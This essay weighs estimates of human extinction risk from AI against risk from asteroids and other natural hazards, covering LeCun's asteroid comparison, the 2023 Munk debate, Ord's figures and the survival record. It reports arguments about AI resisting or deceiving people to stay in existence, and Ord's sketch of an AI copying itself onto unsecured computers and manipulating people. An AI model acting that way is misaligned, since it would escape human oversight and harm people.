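# Is the risk of human extinction from AI smaller than the risk from asteroids and other natural causes?

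## What LeCun said about asteroids, and the 2023 Munk Debate

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, thinks AI is no more likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a much higher estimate for AI in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for AI and about 1 in a million for asteroids, which makes the risk from AI about 100,000 times greater. He estimated the risk from all natural causes together, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, at about 1 in 10,000.

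That gap comes partly from a real disagreement about AI and partly from confusion about what people are counting, which it helps to clear up first.

### Terms and units

Extinction is the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible loss of control to AI in which people live on but no longer decide anything important. Ord's 1 in 10 is for existential catastrophe. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes one, but people use it loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. *List of p(doom) values*, maintained by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to AI development, warns that people often leave out the time span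 as well.

Estimates of the two risks also rest on different kinds of evidence. Scientists can work out how often an asteroid of a given size hits Earth by counting asteroids and craters. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so a p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of one person's confidence that is only as good as that person's reasons.

Then there are the units. If the yearly probability of some disaster is r, and r stays the same from year to year, the probability over a century is

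1 − (1 − r)^100

which for small r is very nearly 100 × r. So 1 in 100 million a year is about 1 in a million a century. Anyone who sets a yearly figure for asteroids beside a century's figure for AI has stretched the gap a hundredfold before the argument starts. The formula suits asteroids, which arrive at a fairly steady rate. It suits AI badly, because the danger, if there is one, would bunch up around the years in which machines overtake people.

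### Tracing the claim

The asteroid comparison appears in accounts of a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), published within days, summarizes the four speakers' positions in a table. It lists LeCun's estimate of the risk as "As small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid". This is a paraphrase by von Wendt, who openly sided with LeCun's opponents and described the table as the positions "as I understood them". In the comments under the post, von Wendt repeated that LeCun had compared the two risks, so LeCun very probably said something like this on stage.

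LeCun's exact words are harder to establish. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short forum post, quotes LeCun as saying that "the risk is negligible". Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, includes a passage recognisable as LeCun's by the turbojet comparison LeCun likes to use. The speaker grants that nobody can disprove the science-fiction scenarios and again calls the risk negligible. In the summary, LeCun neither mentions asteroids nor gives a percentage.

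The percentage had appeared by April 2024, when TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put LeCun's estimate below 0.01% and described that as a smaller chance than that of an asteroid wiping people out. The article doesn't quote LeCun on this, and it refers readers to an unnamed list for other people's estimates. PauseAI's list has LeCun near the bottom, just above the yearly risk of a shark attack, with the note "less likely than an asteroid". Later tables of p(doom) values cite TechRadar for the 0.01%. None of these sources shows that LeCun chose the number, and most likely somebody derived it from a remark about asteroids and others then copied it as his.

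The 0.01% figure also doesn't match the asteroid remark. Read as a probability per century, 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, is Ord's total for all natural risk, and his figure for asteroids is about a hundred times lower. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 20,000 would agree that it is "below 0.01%", but that estimate is still fifty times too high to count as "less likely than an asteroid". Perhaps whoever paired the two claims mistook the natural total for the asteroid risk. The asteroid comparison is a much bolder claim than "below 0.01%", and there is better evidence that LeCun made it.

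### The debate in Toronto

The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. The probabilities below come from von Wendt's summary. The timings come from *Munk AI debate* (2023), a commentary by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also sided with Tegmark and Bengio.

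| Speaker | Side | Chance of existential catastrophe | When AI might match or surpass people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark, MIT physicist and AI researcher | For | Above 10% | 5 to 20 years |
| Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | For | No figure | 5 to 20 years |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Against | As small as that from an asteroid | Perhaps 5 to 20 years, but not through language models |
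| Melanie Mitchell, Santa Fe Institute | Against | Negligible; no figure | Not in the foreseeable future |

Von Wendt's table at first listed Bengio's estimate as 10 to 50%, and Bengio wrote in to correct it. The range was for the chance that superhuman AI arrives, which even a careful listener can confuse with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. It came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

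According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, but von Wendt doesn't say over what period. If the figure is per year, it comes to about 1 in a million per century, which agrees with Ord's estimate. If it is per century, it is a hundred times lower than Ord's. The yearly reading fits better, and on that reading LeCun's comparison commits him to a risk of extinction from AI of about 1 in a million per century.

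The audience voted before and after the debate. At the start, 67% supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the closing vote, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, suggested calling it a draw for the moment, and told ticket-holders to expect a ballot by email. Von Wendt saw a closing result of 61% to 39% at the end of the video, but the organisers later posted 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

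The email ballot provides very little evidence. Nobody has said how many people returned it, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Even a random sample of a thousand replies would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The motion is a bigger problem, because Tegmark told the audience that his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent". On that reading, someone who accepted LeCun's figure of one in a million could consistently have voted for the motion.

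### LeCun's reasons

The Hub, a Canadian outlet, published interviews with all four debaters, and LeCun explained his reasons at length in his. He does not deny that machines will one day be smarter than people. He thinks that engineers will build them gradually, that the machines will not want to dominate, that nobody will deploy an unsafe one, and that the people defending against misuse will have the stronger AI.

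LeCun's gradualism comes from engineering. He calls it a fallacy to think that human-level AI will simply emerge one day, and says people will have to build it deliberately. He expects them to start with systems well below human intelligence, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer), switch them off if they misbehave, and build up from there. He compares asking for safe AI now to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. Jets became safe enough for people to fly without worrying only after decades of hard work.

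Tegmark answered on stage that this kind of refinement may work for weaker technologies but not for one as powerful as superhuman intelligence. Designers can learn from a jet crash that kills the passengers, but an AI that gets out of control might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in a critique of the debate for the podcast MLST, objected that Tegmark offered no credible account of how such a disaster would unfold. That is a fair objection to a confident prediction of doom, but it gives less support to a confident prediction of safety, which also needs an account of how events would unfold.

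Progress since 2023 has come through a series of models, each a step beyond the last, which supports LeCun's argument. But gradual building protects people only if the builders can tell at each step what they have built. The steps have been large and quick, and builders do not specify each ability in advance. LeCun himself told The Hub that very large language models have properties that are "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising".

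LeCun argues from biology that intelligence doesn't itself produce a desire to dominate. He says people seek power over each other because they descend from social animals with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees, whereas orangutans are clever but have no such urge. He adds that the cleverest humans aren't generally the ones who want to be leaders. In his view, machines will have whatever drives their designers give them, so designers will make them subservient. LeCun told the BBC that same month that the fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", Digital Trends reported.

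Bengio answered that a machine might resist or deceive people even without an urge to dominate, because staying in existence and controlling its surroundings would help it achieve almost any goal, including quite ordinary ones. Tegmark made the same point with the example of the rainforest, which people cut down for money, driving species extinct as a by-product without bearing them any ill will. This seems right as a reply to the orangutan argument, but it is less clear how much it adds to the probability of extinction. One commenter under von Wendt's post accepted that a very intelligent machine could in principle have almost any goal, but pointed out that this shows only that a bad outcome is possible, which should not change anyone's estimate much.

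Mitchell also warned about the evidence. Press reports had claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, hired a human worker to solve an online puzzle that keeps bots out, and lied to the worker about being a machine. Mitchell looked into it and found that the model could not access the web. A person had prompted it throughout, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in.

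LeCun believes nobody will deploy an unsafe AI system because people do not want dangerous products, so companies have no reason to make them. If safety proves impossible, he argues, everyone will stop. His example is the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which their backers gave up as too dangerous. Tegmark's counterexamples were drug makers, who asked for trust and killed a lot of people before the United States created a regulator, and tobacco companies, which asked for the same trust. He also argued that even careful people get trapped, because a company or army that keeps humans in charge loses to one that hands decisions to AI.

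In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Millions of people had found out that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more, while the work went on. Those researchers may be wrong about the risk, but LeCun's premise is about what builders do when they doubt that something is safe, and many of them keep building it. LeCun's partial answer, as reported by Fortune (2026), is that AI chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". That is a much less convincing explanation for the alarm of a researcher who is resigning.

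The two sides are partly talking past each other, as Byrnes illustrated with an analogy. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outside observer can call the danger small, but it is small because the fire chief thinks about it all day. LeCun's estimate already assumes that others will do safety work. Bengio argued against him on stage that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem has agreed that there is a problem.

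On misuse, LeCun accepts that bad actors will get hold of AI, but expects the good people, who are more numerous and better funded, to have more powerful AI. Social networks already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Bengio thought that once systems smarter than people were easy to obtain, somebody would almost certainly give one a catastrophic instruction, out of malice or misunderstanding. Superior numbers are a good defence against small, frequent attacks like those on social networks, but a weaker one if a single successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. LeCun conceded in the debate that the attacker sometimes has the advantage.

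If gradual testing, docile design and the refusal to deploy unsafe systems each had a 1% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that all three fail would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. LeCun could therefore reach the asteroid figure, but only if he were nearly certain that each safeguard would work, their failures were independent, and misuse added no risk.

The weak part of the argument is the assumption that the safeguards would fail independently. Byrnes argues that LeCun's case depends on a single technical belief, that LeCun knows in outline how to build a subservient machine of human-level intelligence. If that belief is false, the machines are not docile, the tests may not reveal it, and the defenders have no trustworthy AI to use. LeCun told The Hub that "we haven't built" this design, "so we don't know if it works", but a few sentences later he said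 that he had a solution and wasn't worried. An untested design is weak support for an estimate as low as one in a million.

### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell's estimate was similarly low, but LeCun does not share her reasoning. She thinks nobody is close to building the kind of AI that could threaten humanity. She argues that language models lack desires and agency, and that they learn from text, while people learn by having bodies and acting on the world from infancy. Much of what people learn this way is never written down. She also notes that researchers in the 1950s and 60s expected superintelligent machines and were wrong.

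Mitchell also argued against a scenario common in warnings about AI, in which a superintelligent machine misunderstands a request and destroys humanity while carrying it out. She argued that a machine asked to fix the climate would not be more intelligent than people if it failed to understand that they don't want to die in the process. The only scenario she found plausible was deliberate misuse, and she trusted the many layers of institutions and technology that an attacker would have to get through.

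Byrnes replied to the point about misunderstanding that someone can know what people want without caring about it, as intelligent human sociopaths demonstrate. On timing, he agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end, but thought it reckless to be 99% sure that no other approach would succeed within thirty years. Deep learning was itself obscure thirty years before the debate. He also argued that a distant threat can still be real. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, he noted, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

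Mitchell's case has held up less well than LeCun's because it relied more on what machines could not do. By the end of 2026, language models were proving mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades and carrying out long tasks on their own. Mitchell said she saw no sign of machines replacing people in every part of life, and they still do not, but "not in any near future" is now much harder to defend.

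### The bet on language models

LeCun made one testable prediction in 2023. He told The Hub that within five years the kind of language model then in use, which writes by predicting one word after another, would disappear, replaced by systems that are easier to control and can reason and plan. The five years end in June 2028. With a year and a half left, the leading AI systems are still language models, and they can now do a good deal of the reasoning and planning that LeCun expected only from their successors.

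LeCun has not changed his mind about their limits. At Davos in 2025, in a session that the World Economic Forum transcribed, he said that no robot could do what a cat can do. In his account, language is easier to model because it consists of separate symbols, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody can do that for everything that might happen next in a video. He may well be right about robots, but that does not settle whether a system needs a cat's grasp of the physical world to be dangerous.

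The bet matters because LeCun told The Hub in the same answer that language models are "intrinsically unsafe". This did not worry him, since he did not believe that making them bigger would ever produce human-level intelligence. Without that belief, his view of these systems would be alarming. His low estimate assumed that the industry would abandon language models, which it has not done so far.

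### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to work on the alternative. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and Axios calls him its founder. His tone has stayed much the same. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S.", according to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*. In the 2026 interview reported by Fortune, he complained that such talk was depressing high school students.

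In September 2026, Axios reported a different comparison from LeCun. He said that any estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Axios does not date the remark. It may come from LeCun's Axios interview that Fortune covered in May, but Fortune's report does not make this clear.

This is a far weaker claim than the one about asteroids, because it only places the risk from AI below the risk of nuclear war, which is high. Someone who put the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 1 in 10 could agree with LeCun's sentence and still put the chance of AI doom at 1 in 100, ten thousand times the risk from an asteroid.

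## How the risk from asteroids and other natural causes is measured

Researchers estimate the risk of human extinction from natural causes in two ways. One is to list the known hazards and estimate how often each occurs and how likely it would be to kill everyone. The other is to set aside the individual causes and estimate how high the total risk could be, given how long humans have survived. The two methods use different data and have different weaknesses, so if they agree, both estimates are somewhat more credible.

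### Counting asteroids

Suppose an asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once every 100 million years. The chance of an impact is then 1 in 100 million a year, or about 1 in a million a century. The chance of extinction is lower, because some people might survive.

Smaller asteroids hit far more often. The first three intervals in the table come from *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024), which started from more than 15,000 near-Earth objects detected by one telescope survey and corrected for those the survey would tend to miss. It then converted brightness into size using infrared data on how dark asteroids are, since a dark asteroid must be bigger than a pale one to look equally bright. The last row comes from Ord's interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. The other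 discovery figures come from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Share found | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 19,000 to 24,000 years | About 45% | Devastates a region |
| Over 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 years | About 95% | Global effects |
| Over 5 km | About 33 million years | No separate figure | Could disrupt photosynthesis worldwide |
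| Over 10 km | About 150 million years | Probably all (four known) | As for the dinosaurs |

The shares are approximate. NASA counts 874 known asteroids over 1 km, more than the 830 that Nesvorný and colleagues estimate exist in total. The two figures are compatible because the estimate has a margin of error of 60 either way and astronomers infer most diameters from brightness.

The average impact rate is the right measure of risk only for asteroids whose orbits are unknown. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid, they can calculate where it will be for the next century, and no known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that for asteroids over 10 km across, this knowledge lowers the estimated risk for the coming century to at most a hundredth of the average, or about 1 in 150 million.

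The same reasoning works for asteroids over 1 km wide. They hit Earth about once every 600,000 years, so an average century has a 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact. If only the undiscovered 5% could hit this century, the chance falls to about 1 in 120,000.

All this assumes that surveys haven't missed some whole population of asteroids. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they haven't. The team simulated the orbits of 5 million near-Earth asteroids over 150 years, and three hit Earth. That scales to one real impact by an asteroid over 140 m about every 11,000 years. The result is rough because it rests on only three hits, but estimates of the impact rate have stayed broadly similar since the 1940s, even as astronomers found thousands more asteroids. Nugent and colleagues infer that undiscovered asteroids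 travel on much the same orbits as known ones, with a possible exception for objects from other stars.

The estimated extinction risk from asteroids is low because none of the largest ones is on course to hit Earth, and deflection has little to do with it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid's moon about 150 m across, and changed its orbital period by 33 minutes. A similar mission could plausibly stop an asteroid of that size, given years or decades of warning, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that humanity had no means of deflection available. According to Wiblin and colleagues, no proposed method would work on an asteroid big enough to cause extinction.

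The objects that surveys have yet to find are mostly smaller ones. The US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 m by 2020. *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, by NASA's Office of Inspector General, describes the agency as still about 45% short, with one full-time federal employee in the responsible office. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due by 2028, should meet the target within 10 to 12 years of launch. The delay matters a great deal for any region that one of these objects hits, but it hardly affects the chance of human extinction.

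### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance at 3.1%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes this as the highest probability the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5% a day later, and soon to 0.004% after further observations.

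If an asteroid is going to narrowly miss Earth, we should expect its estimated probability of impact to rise and then drop sharply. Early observations leave a wide range of possible orbits, a few of which hit Earth. As the range narrows, those few make up a growing share of the remaining orbits, until a further observation rules them all out.

NASA (2026) now expects asteroid 2024 YR4 to pass about 21,200 km above the lunar surface, based on James Webb Space Telescope observations from February 2026. News stories still cite the earlier, outdated estimate of a 4.3% chance that it would hit the Moon. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the same data also rule out a collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

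The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at about 30,000 times Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids this century, but it added practically nothing to the chance of extinction because the asteroid was too small. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives its width as 40 to 90 m, large enough to cause severe local damage. A 10 km asteroid is about 170 times as wide as a 60 m one and has more than 4 million times the volume.

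Nugent and colleagues found that an asteroid over 140 m is more likely to hit Earth than lightning is to strike any given individual. The comparison is between the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth and the chance of a strike on one particular person, which are easy to confuse.

### Ord's figures, one by one

Ord's table in *The Precipice* gives one figure for asteroids and comets together. Like his figure for AI, it covers existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, not only extinction.

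| Natural hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural risk | About 1 in 10,000 |

Supervolcanoes account for about 99% of the sum of the three separate figures, and asteroids and comets for about 1%. The 1 in 10,000 figure sometimes cited as "the asteroid risk" is therefore almost entirely the risk from supervolcanoes.

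Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that there are firm scientific numbers for things like impact rates, but that the table contains his own subjective estimates, accurate only to an order of magnitude. Readers of his chapters need not accept them.

Comets may account for much of the risk in the first row. NASA usually says they are about a hundred times less likely than asteroids to hit Earth, and Ord accepts this for impacts overall. But a larger share of comets are big, so at 10 km and above, comets and asteroids are about equally likely to hit. Comets also tend to arrive faster, and the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. They come from the outer solar system with little warning, so astronomers cannot rule out an impact over the next century the way they have for the biggest asteroids.

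Ord puts the chance of a supervolcanic eruption that throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock at about 1 in 200 per century. For the chance of existential catastrophe from these eruptions to be 1 in 10,000 per century, about one in fifty of them would have to cause one. Much as with an asteroid impact, fine particles would rise too high for rain to wash them out, the Earth would cool and darken, and harvests would fail.

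Both parts of that calculation are poorly supported. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists two published estimates of how often such eruptions happen. The first, from 2004, is one every 1.1 million years, and the second, from 2018, is one every 17,000 years, about 65 times as often. The one-in-fifty figure has even less evidence behind it. The Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, was the most severe of the past 2 million years, and some researchers once thought it had nearly wiped humans out. Archaeologists have since found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. Volcanologists generally doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone.

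Exploding stars add almost nothing to the risk of extinction. A supernova would have to happen within about 30 light years to do serious harm, mainly by damaging the ozone layer, and no star that close seems likely to explode soon. Gamma-ray bursts, narrower and more intense flashes from rare supernovae or colliding neutron stars, reach further but in fewer directions. Ord estimates that they expose about the same volume of space to a lethal dose of radiation as supernovae do.

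Ord leaves natural pandemics out of the total, although he estimates their risk at 1 in 10,000 as well. Crowding and air travel may have made them more dangerous than they were for most of human history, and medicine may have made them less so. The second method therefore doesn't apply to them, because it works only if the past was at least as dangerous as the present.

### The track record

The list of hazards might be incomplete, since scientists discovered many of the entries only in the last hundred years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get round this by using the fact that humans are still here. If the yearly probability of extinction from all natural causes is r, the chance of surviving T years is

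(1 − r)^T ≈ e^(−rT)

If r is high and T is long, this becomes tiny, and it is reasonable to reject a value of r that makes human survival a freak event. To find the rate at which survival has some small probability p, solve for r:

r = ln(1/p) / T

Fossils show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were higher than ln(1/p) / 200,000, the chance of humans surviving that long would be less than p. With p set at one in a million, the limit is 13.8 / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. A less strict test sets p at one in ten, which gives a limit of about 1 in 87,000 a year.

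The answer depends on when the clock starts. In the table below, the per-century figures are the yearly ones multiplied by 100.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly bound (p = 1 in 10) | Per century (p = 1 in 10) | Per century (p = 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
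| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 2,560 | 1 in 420 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far below them. Each is based on how badly that rate fits the evidence compared with a very low one. This does not mean there is a 90% chance that the rate is below 1 in 87,000, because that probability also depends on what else is known about natural hazards. If the rate varied over the period, the same calculation limits its average.

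Ord's estimate of the total natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, is just below the upper bound derived from the survival of the genus *Homo*. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone would allow a risk more than ten times as high. The survival record is therefore consistent with Ord's estimate, but it supports a number that low only if the longer record of the genus is the right one to use.

The genus *Homo* has survived for 2 million years, but most of its species have not. The extinct *Homo erectus* lasted at least 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. A genus can lose most of its species and still survive, so its record is weaker evidence about the danger to any single species. On the other hand, *Homo sapiens*, the only species left, now lives on every continent and eats almost anything. For most of its history it lived only in Africa, where a disaster on that one continent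 could have wiped it out.

### Survivorship bias

Humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck rather than a low risk of extinction, because if humans had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to do the calculation.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step to the model. After modern humans appear, something else, such as language or writing, has to develop before anyone can date fossils and study the record. If that step has the same chance of happening every year, the bias is small. Even when the step would normally take far longer than 200,000 years, the one-in-ten bound only loosens from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000.

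A high natural risk would also affect how long a history survivors look back on. Suppose natural disasters typically killed off a species like ours within 1,000 years. The few species that developed science would have done so extremely fast, and they would look back on about 1,000 years of history. Humans look back on 200,000 years, so the natural risk we face is probably not that high.

This reply fails if a species cannot develop science early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species with scientists would have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world was, so the scientists could not use that survival to estimate the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed development time implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread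 in Europe and western Asia.

That evidence is only suggestive, because writing and science came late everywhere. But the argument holds even if early science is unlikely. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, only about one species in 500 million would last 200,000 years. Even if just one in a million developed science within its first few thousand years, those species would greatly outnumber the ones that developed it late. Ord was more cautious in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. He called the theory of such observer effects very confusing and accepted that some versions would create problems for parts of his book.

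### Other species and past catastrophes

Other animals provide a check that is much less affected by this bias, since most of them could have died out and people would still be here to study them. The highest typical rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 5,600 per century for any one species. Other estimates are lower, some many times lower. Hominin species (humans and their extinct close relatives) typically lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on how one corrects for gaps in the fossil record. That implies an extinction risk of around 1 in 10,000 per century, close to Ord's total.

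These rates probably overstate the danger to people now. Species mostly disappear through slow changes in climate or competition with other species, and humans may have driven some other hominins extinct. If only a worldwide catastrophe could kill a species as widespread as ours, mass extinctions are the better comparison. There have been five major ones in 541 million years, or about 1 in a million per century. Including 13 smaller ones raises the rate to about 1 in 300,000. On this comparison, Ord's total looks 30 to 100 times too high.

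### Dangers our ancestors never faced

Humanity's survival record puts an upper limit only on risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Two hundred thousand years without a nuclear war is no evidence about the risk of one, because nuclear weapons did not exist for almost all of that time. The same is true of engineered diseases and AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower of those odds would give a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the yearly risk from all natural causes.

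This doesn't show that the new dangers are large. Ord likewise argues that the long record is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk from asteroids, but that there is no such reason for human-made risks. Estimates of those risks have to rest on other arguments.

Some risks are partly natural and partly human-made. A small asteroid could explode over a nuclear-armed country and be mistaken for an attack. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, objects that the bound does not account for how ancient hazards might interact with the weak points of modern civilization. Modern societies depend on power grids and long supply chains, which early humans did not have. The objection is stronger for the collapse of civilization than for extinction, which would also require the death of people who could live without a grid. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if modern conditions pushed a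 natural risk to more than double their bound, most of that risk would be human-made.

### Lower estimates

Some people think even Ord's figures for natural risks are far too high. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, puts the risk of extinction from asteroids much lower than Ord does, and there is a good case for a lower estimate. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid over 1 km across hits this century is about 1 in 120,000. For asteroids alone to reach Ord's 1 in a million, roughly one in eight of those impacts would have to cause an existential catastrophe. Most of these asteroids would be close to 1 km across, and some researchers doubt that an impact of that size would cause even a global catastrophe. The largest asteroids would be far more deadly, but astronomers have probably found them all, and some scholars think groups of people would survive even an impact like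 the one that killed the dinosaurs. The risk from comets is the best reason not to make the estimate much lower.

How far the extinction risk falls below the impact rate depends almost entirely on what happens after an impact, which is poorly understood. Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has observed a large one hit Earth, so models of the dust, cold and failed harvests rely on evidence from events such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. The extinction risk can't exceed the impact rate, however deadly an impact would be, and it could be far lower because the chance that an impact kills everyone could be close to zero. The impact rate is therefore more likely to overstate the extinction risk than to understate it.

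## Where the 1 in 10 estimate for AI comes from, and the case against it

### From asteroids to AI

Asteroids were the first extinction threat that scientists studied properly, though the research started surprisingly late. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, which some had attributed to volcanoes. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his son Walter proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. The US Congress then backed a search for asteroids, and a comet that crashed into Jupiter in 1994 and two Hollywood asteroid films in 1998 kept the public interested. Ord calls asteroids a "poster child" for existential risk because people agree that a big enough impact would be a catastrophe.

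The philosopher Nick Bostrom ranked AI well above natural hazards in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He listed eleven ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly from most to least likely in his view. Badly programmed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, came fourth, and asteroids and comets came tenth. He reasoned that humanity had a long record of surviving natural hazards, and that people could not learn to handle new technologies by trial and error if the first error could be the last. He gave no figure for AI alone, but thought it would be a mistake to put the total risk of existential catastrophe below 25%.

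*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, had a chapter on asteroid and comet impacts and another on AI. The impacts chapter could draw on evidence from craters and orbits, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the AI chapter, had no comparable data. He argued that most possible minds would not share human values, that an AI able to improve itself might very quickly surpass humans, and that it could destroy people without hating them, because it had other uses for their atoms.

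That summer Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at a conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was 5%, compared with 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 19% for all causes together. They didn't ask about asteroids. The poll was small and informal, and the participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, so the 5% is weak evidence of what scientists in general believed.

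Scholars of extinction therefore ranked AI above asteroids years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Critics can fairly say that these scholars relied on argument alone, since no machine at the time came close to the kind they described. But the early date counts against LeCun's suggestion that the alarm comes from companies promoting their products.

### How Ord gets to 1 in 10

Ord splits the risk from AI into two questions. He puts the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years at about 50%. If they do, he gives humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance that it doesn't:

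0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

He takes the 50% partly from his own knowledge of the field and partly from surveys in which both AI researchers and the public gave answers of about that size. The surveys are less reliable than they look. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, points out that researchers in one of them gave even odds by 2061 when asked about machines doing every task, but by 2138 when asked about every occupation. Still, the 50% is now the less controversial half of the calculation. After the progress of the last few years, 50% within a century looks low, if anything.

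There is much less evidence for the 20%. Ord argues that humans control the planet, and orangutans don't, because of our intelligence and the communication and teamwork it allows. Something more intelligent could take that position from us. He adds that the people trying to make AI share human values find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, so it is hard to be much more than 80% confident of a good outcome. This argument relies on an analogy and the outlook of researchers in a small field, many of whom joined it because they were already worried.

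Ord also describes how an AI without a body might gain power. It could copy itself onto millions of unsecured computers, use money, threats or temptation to get people to act for it, and build something like a criminal underworld with the resources of a state. He notes that Hitler and Stalin each started as one person and came to control a large share of the world's military power by manipulating other people.

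Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that the clearer the danger, the less likely anyone is to switch the machine on. Ord replied that clear danger had not stopped countries from building nuclear weapons. He was more worried that the arguments would stay uncertain. If some developers put the risk at 50%, some at 20% and some at 2%, those who think it is small will be the ones who go ahead.

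### What the figure covers

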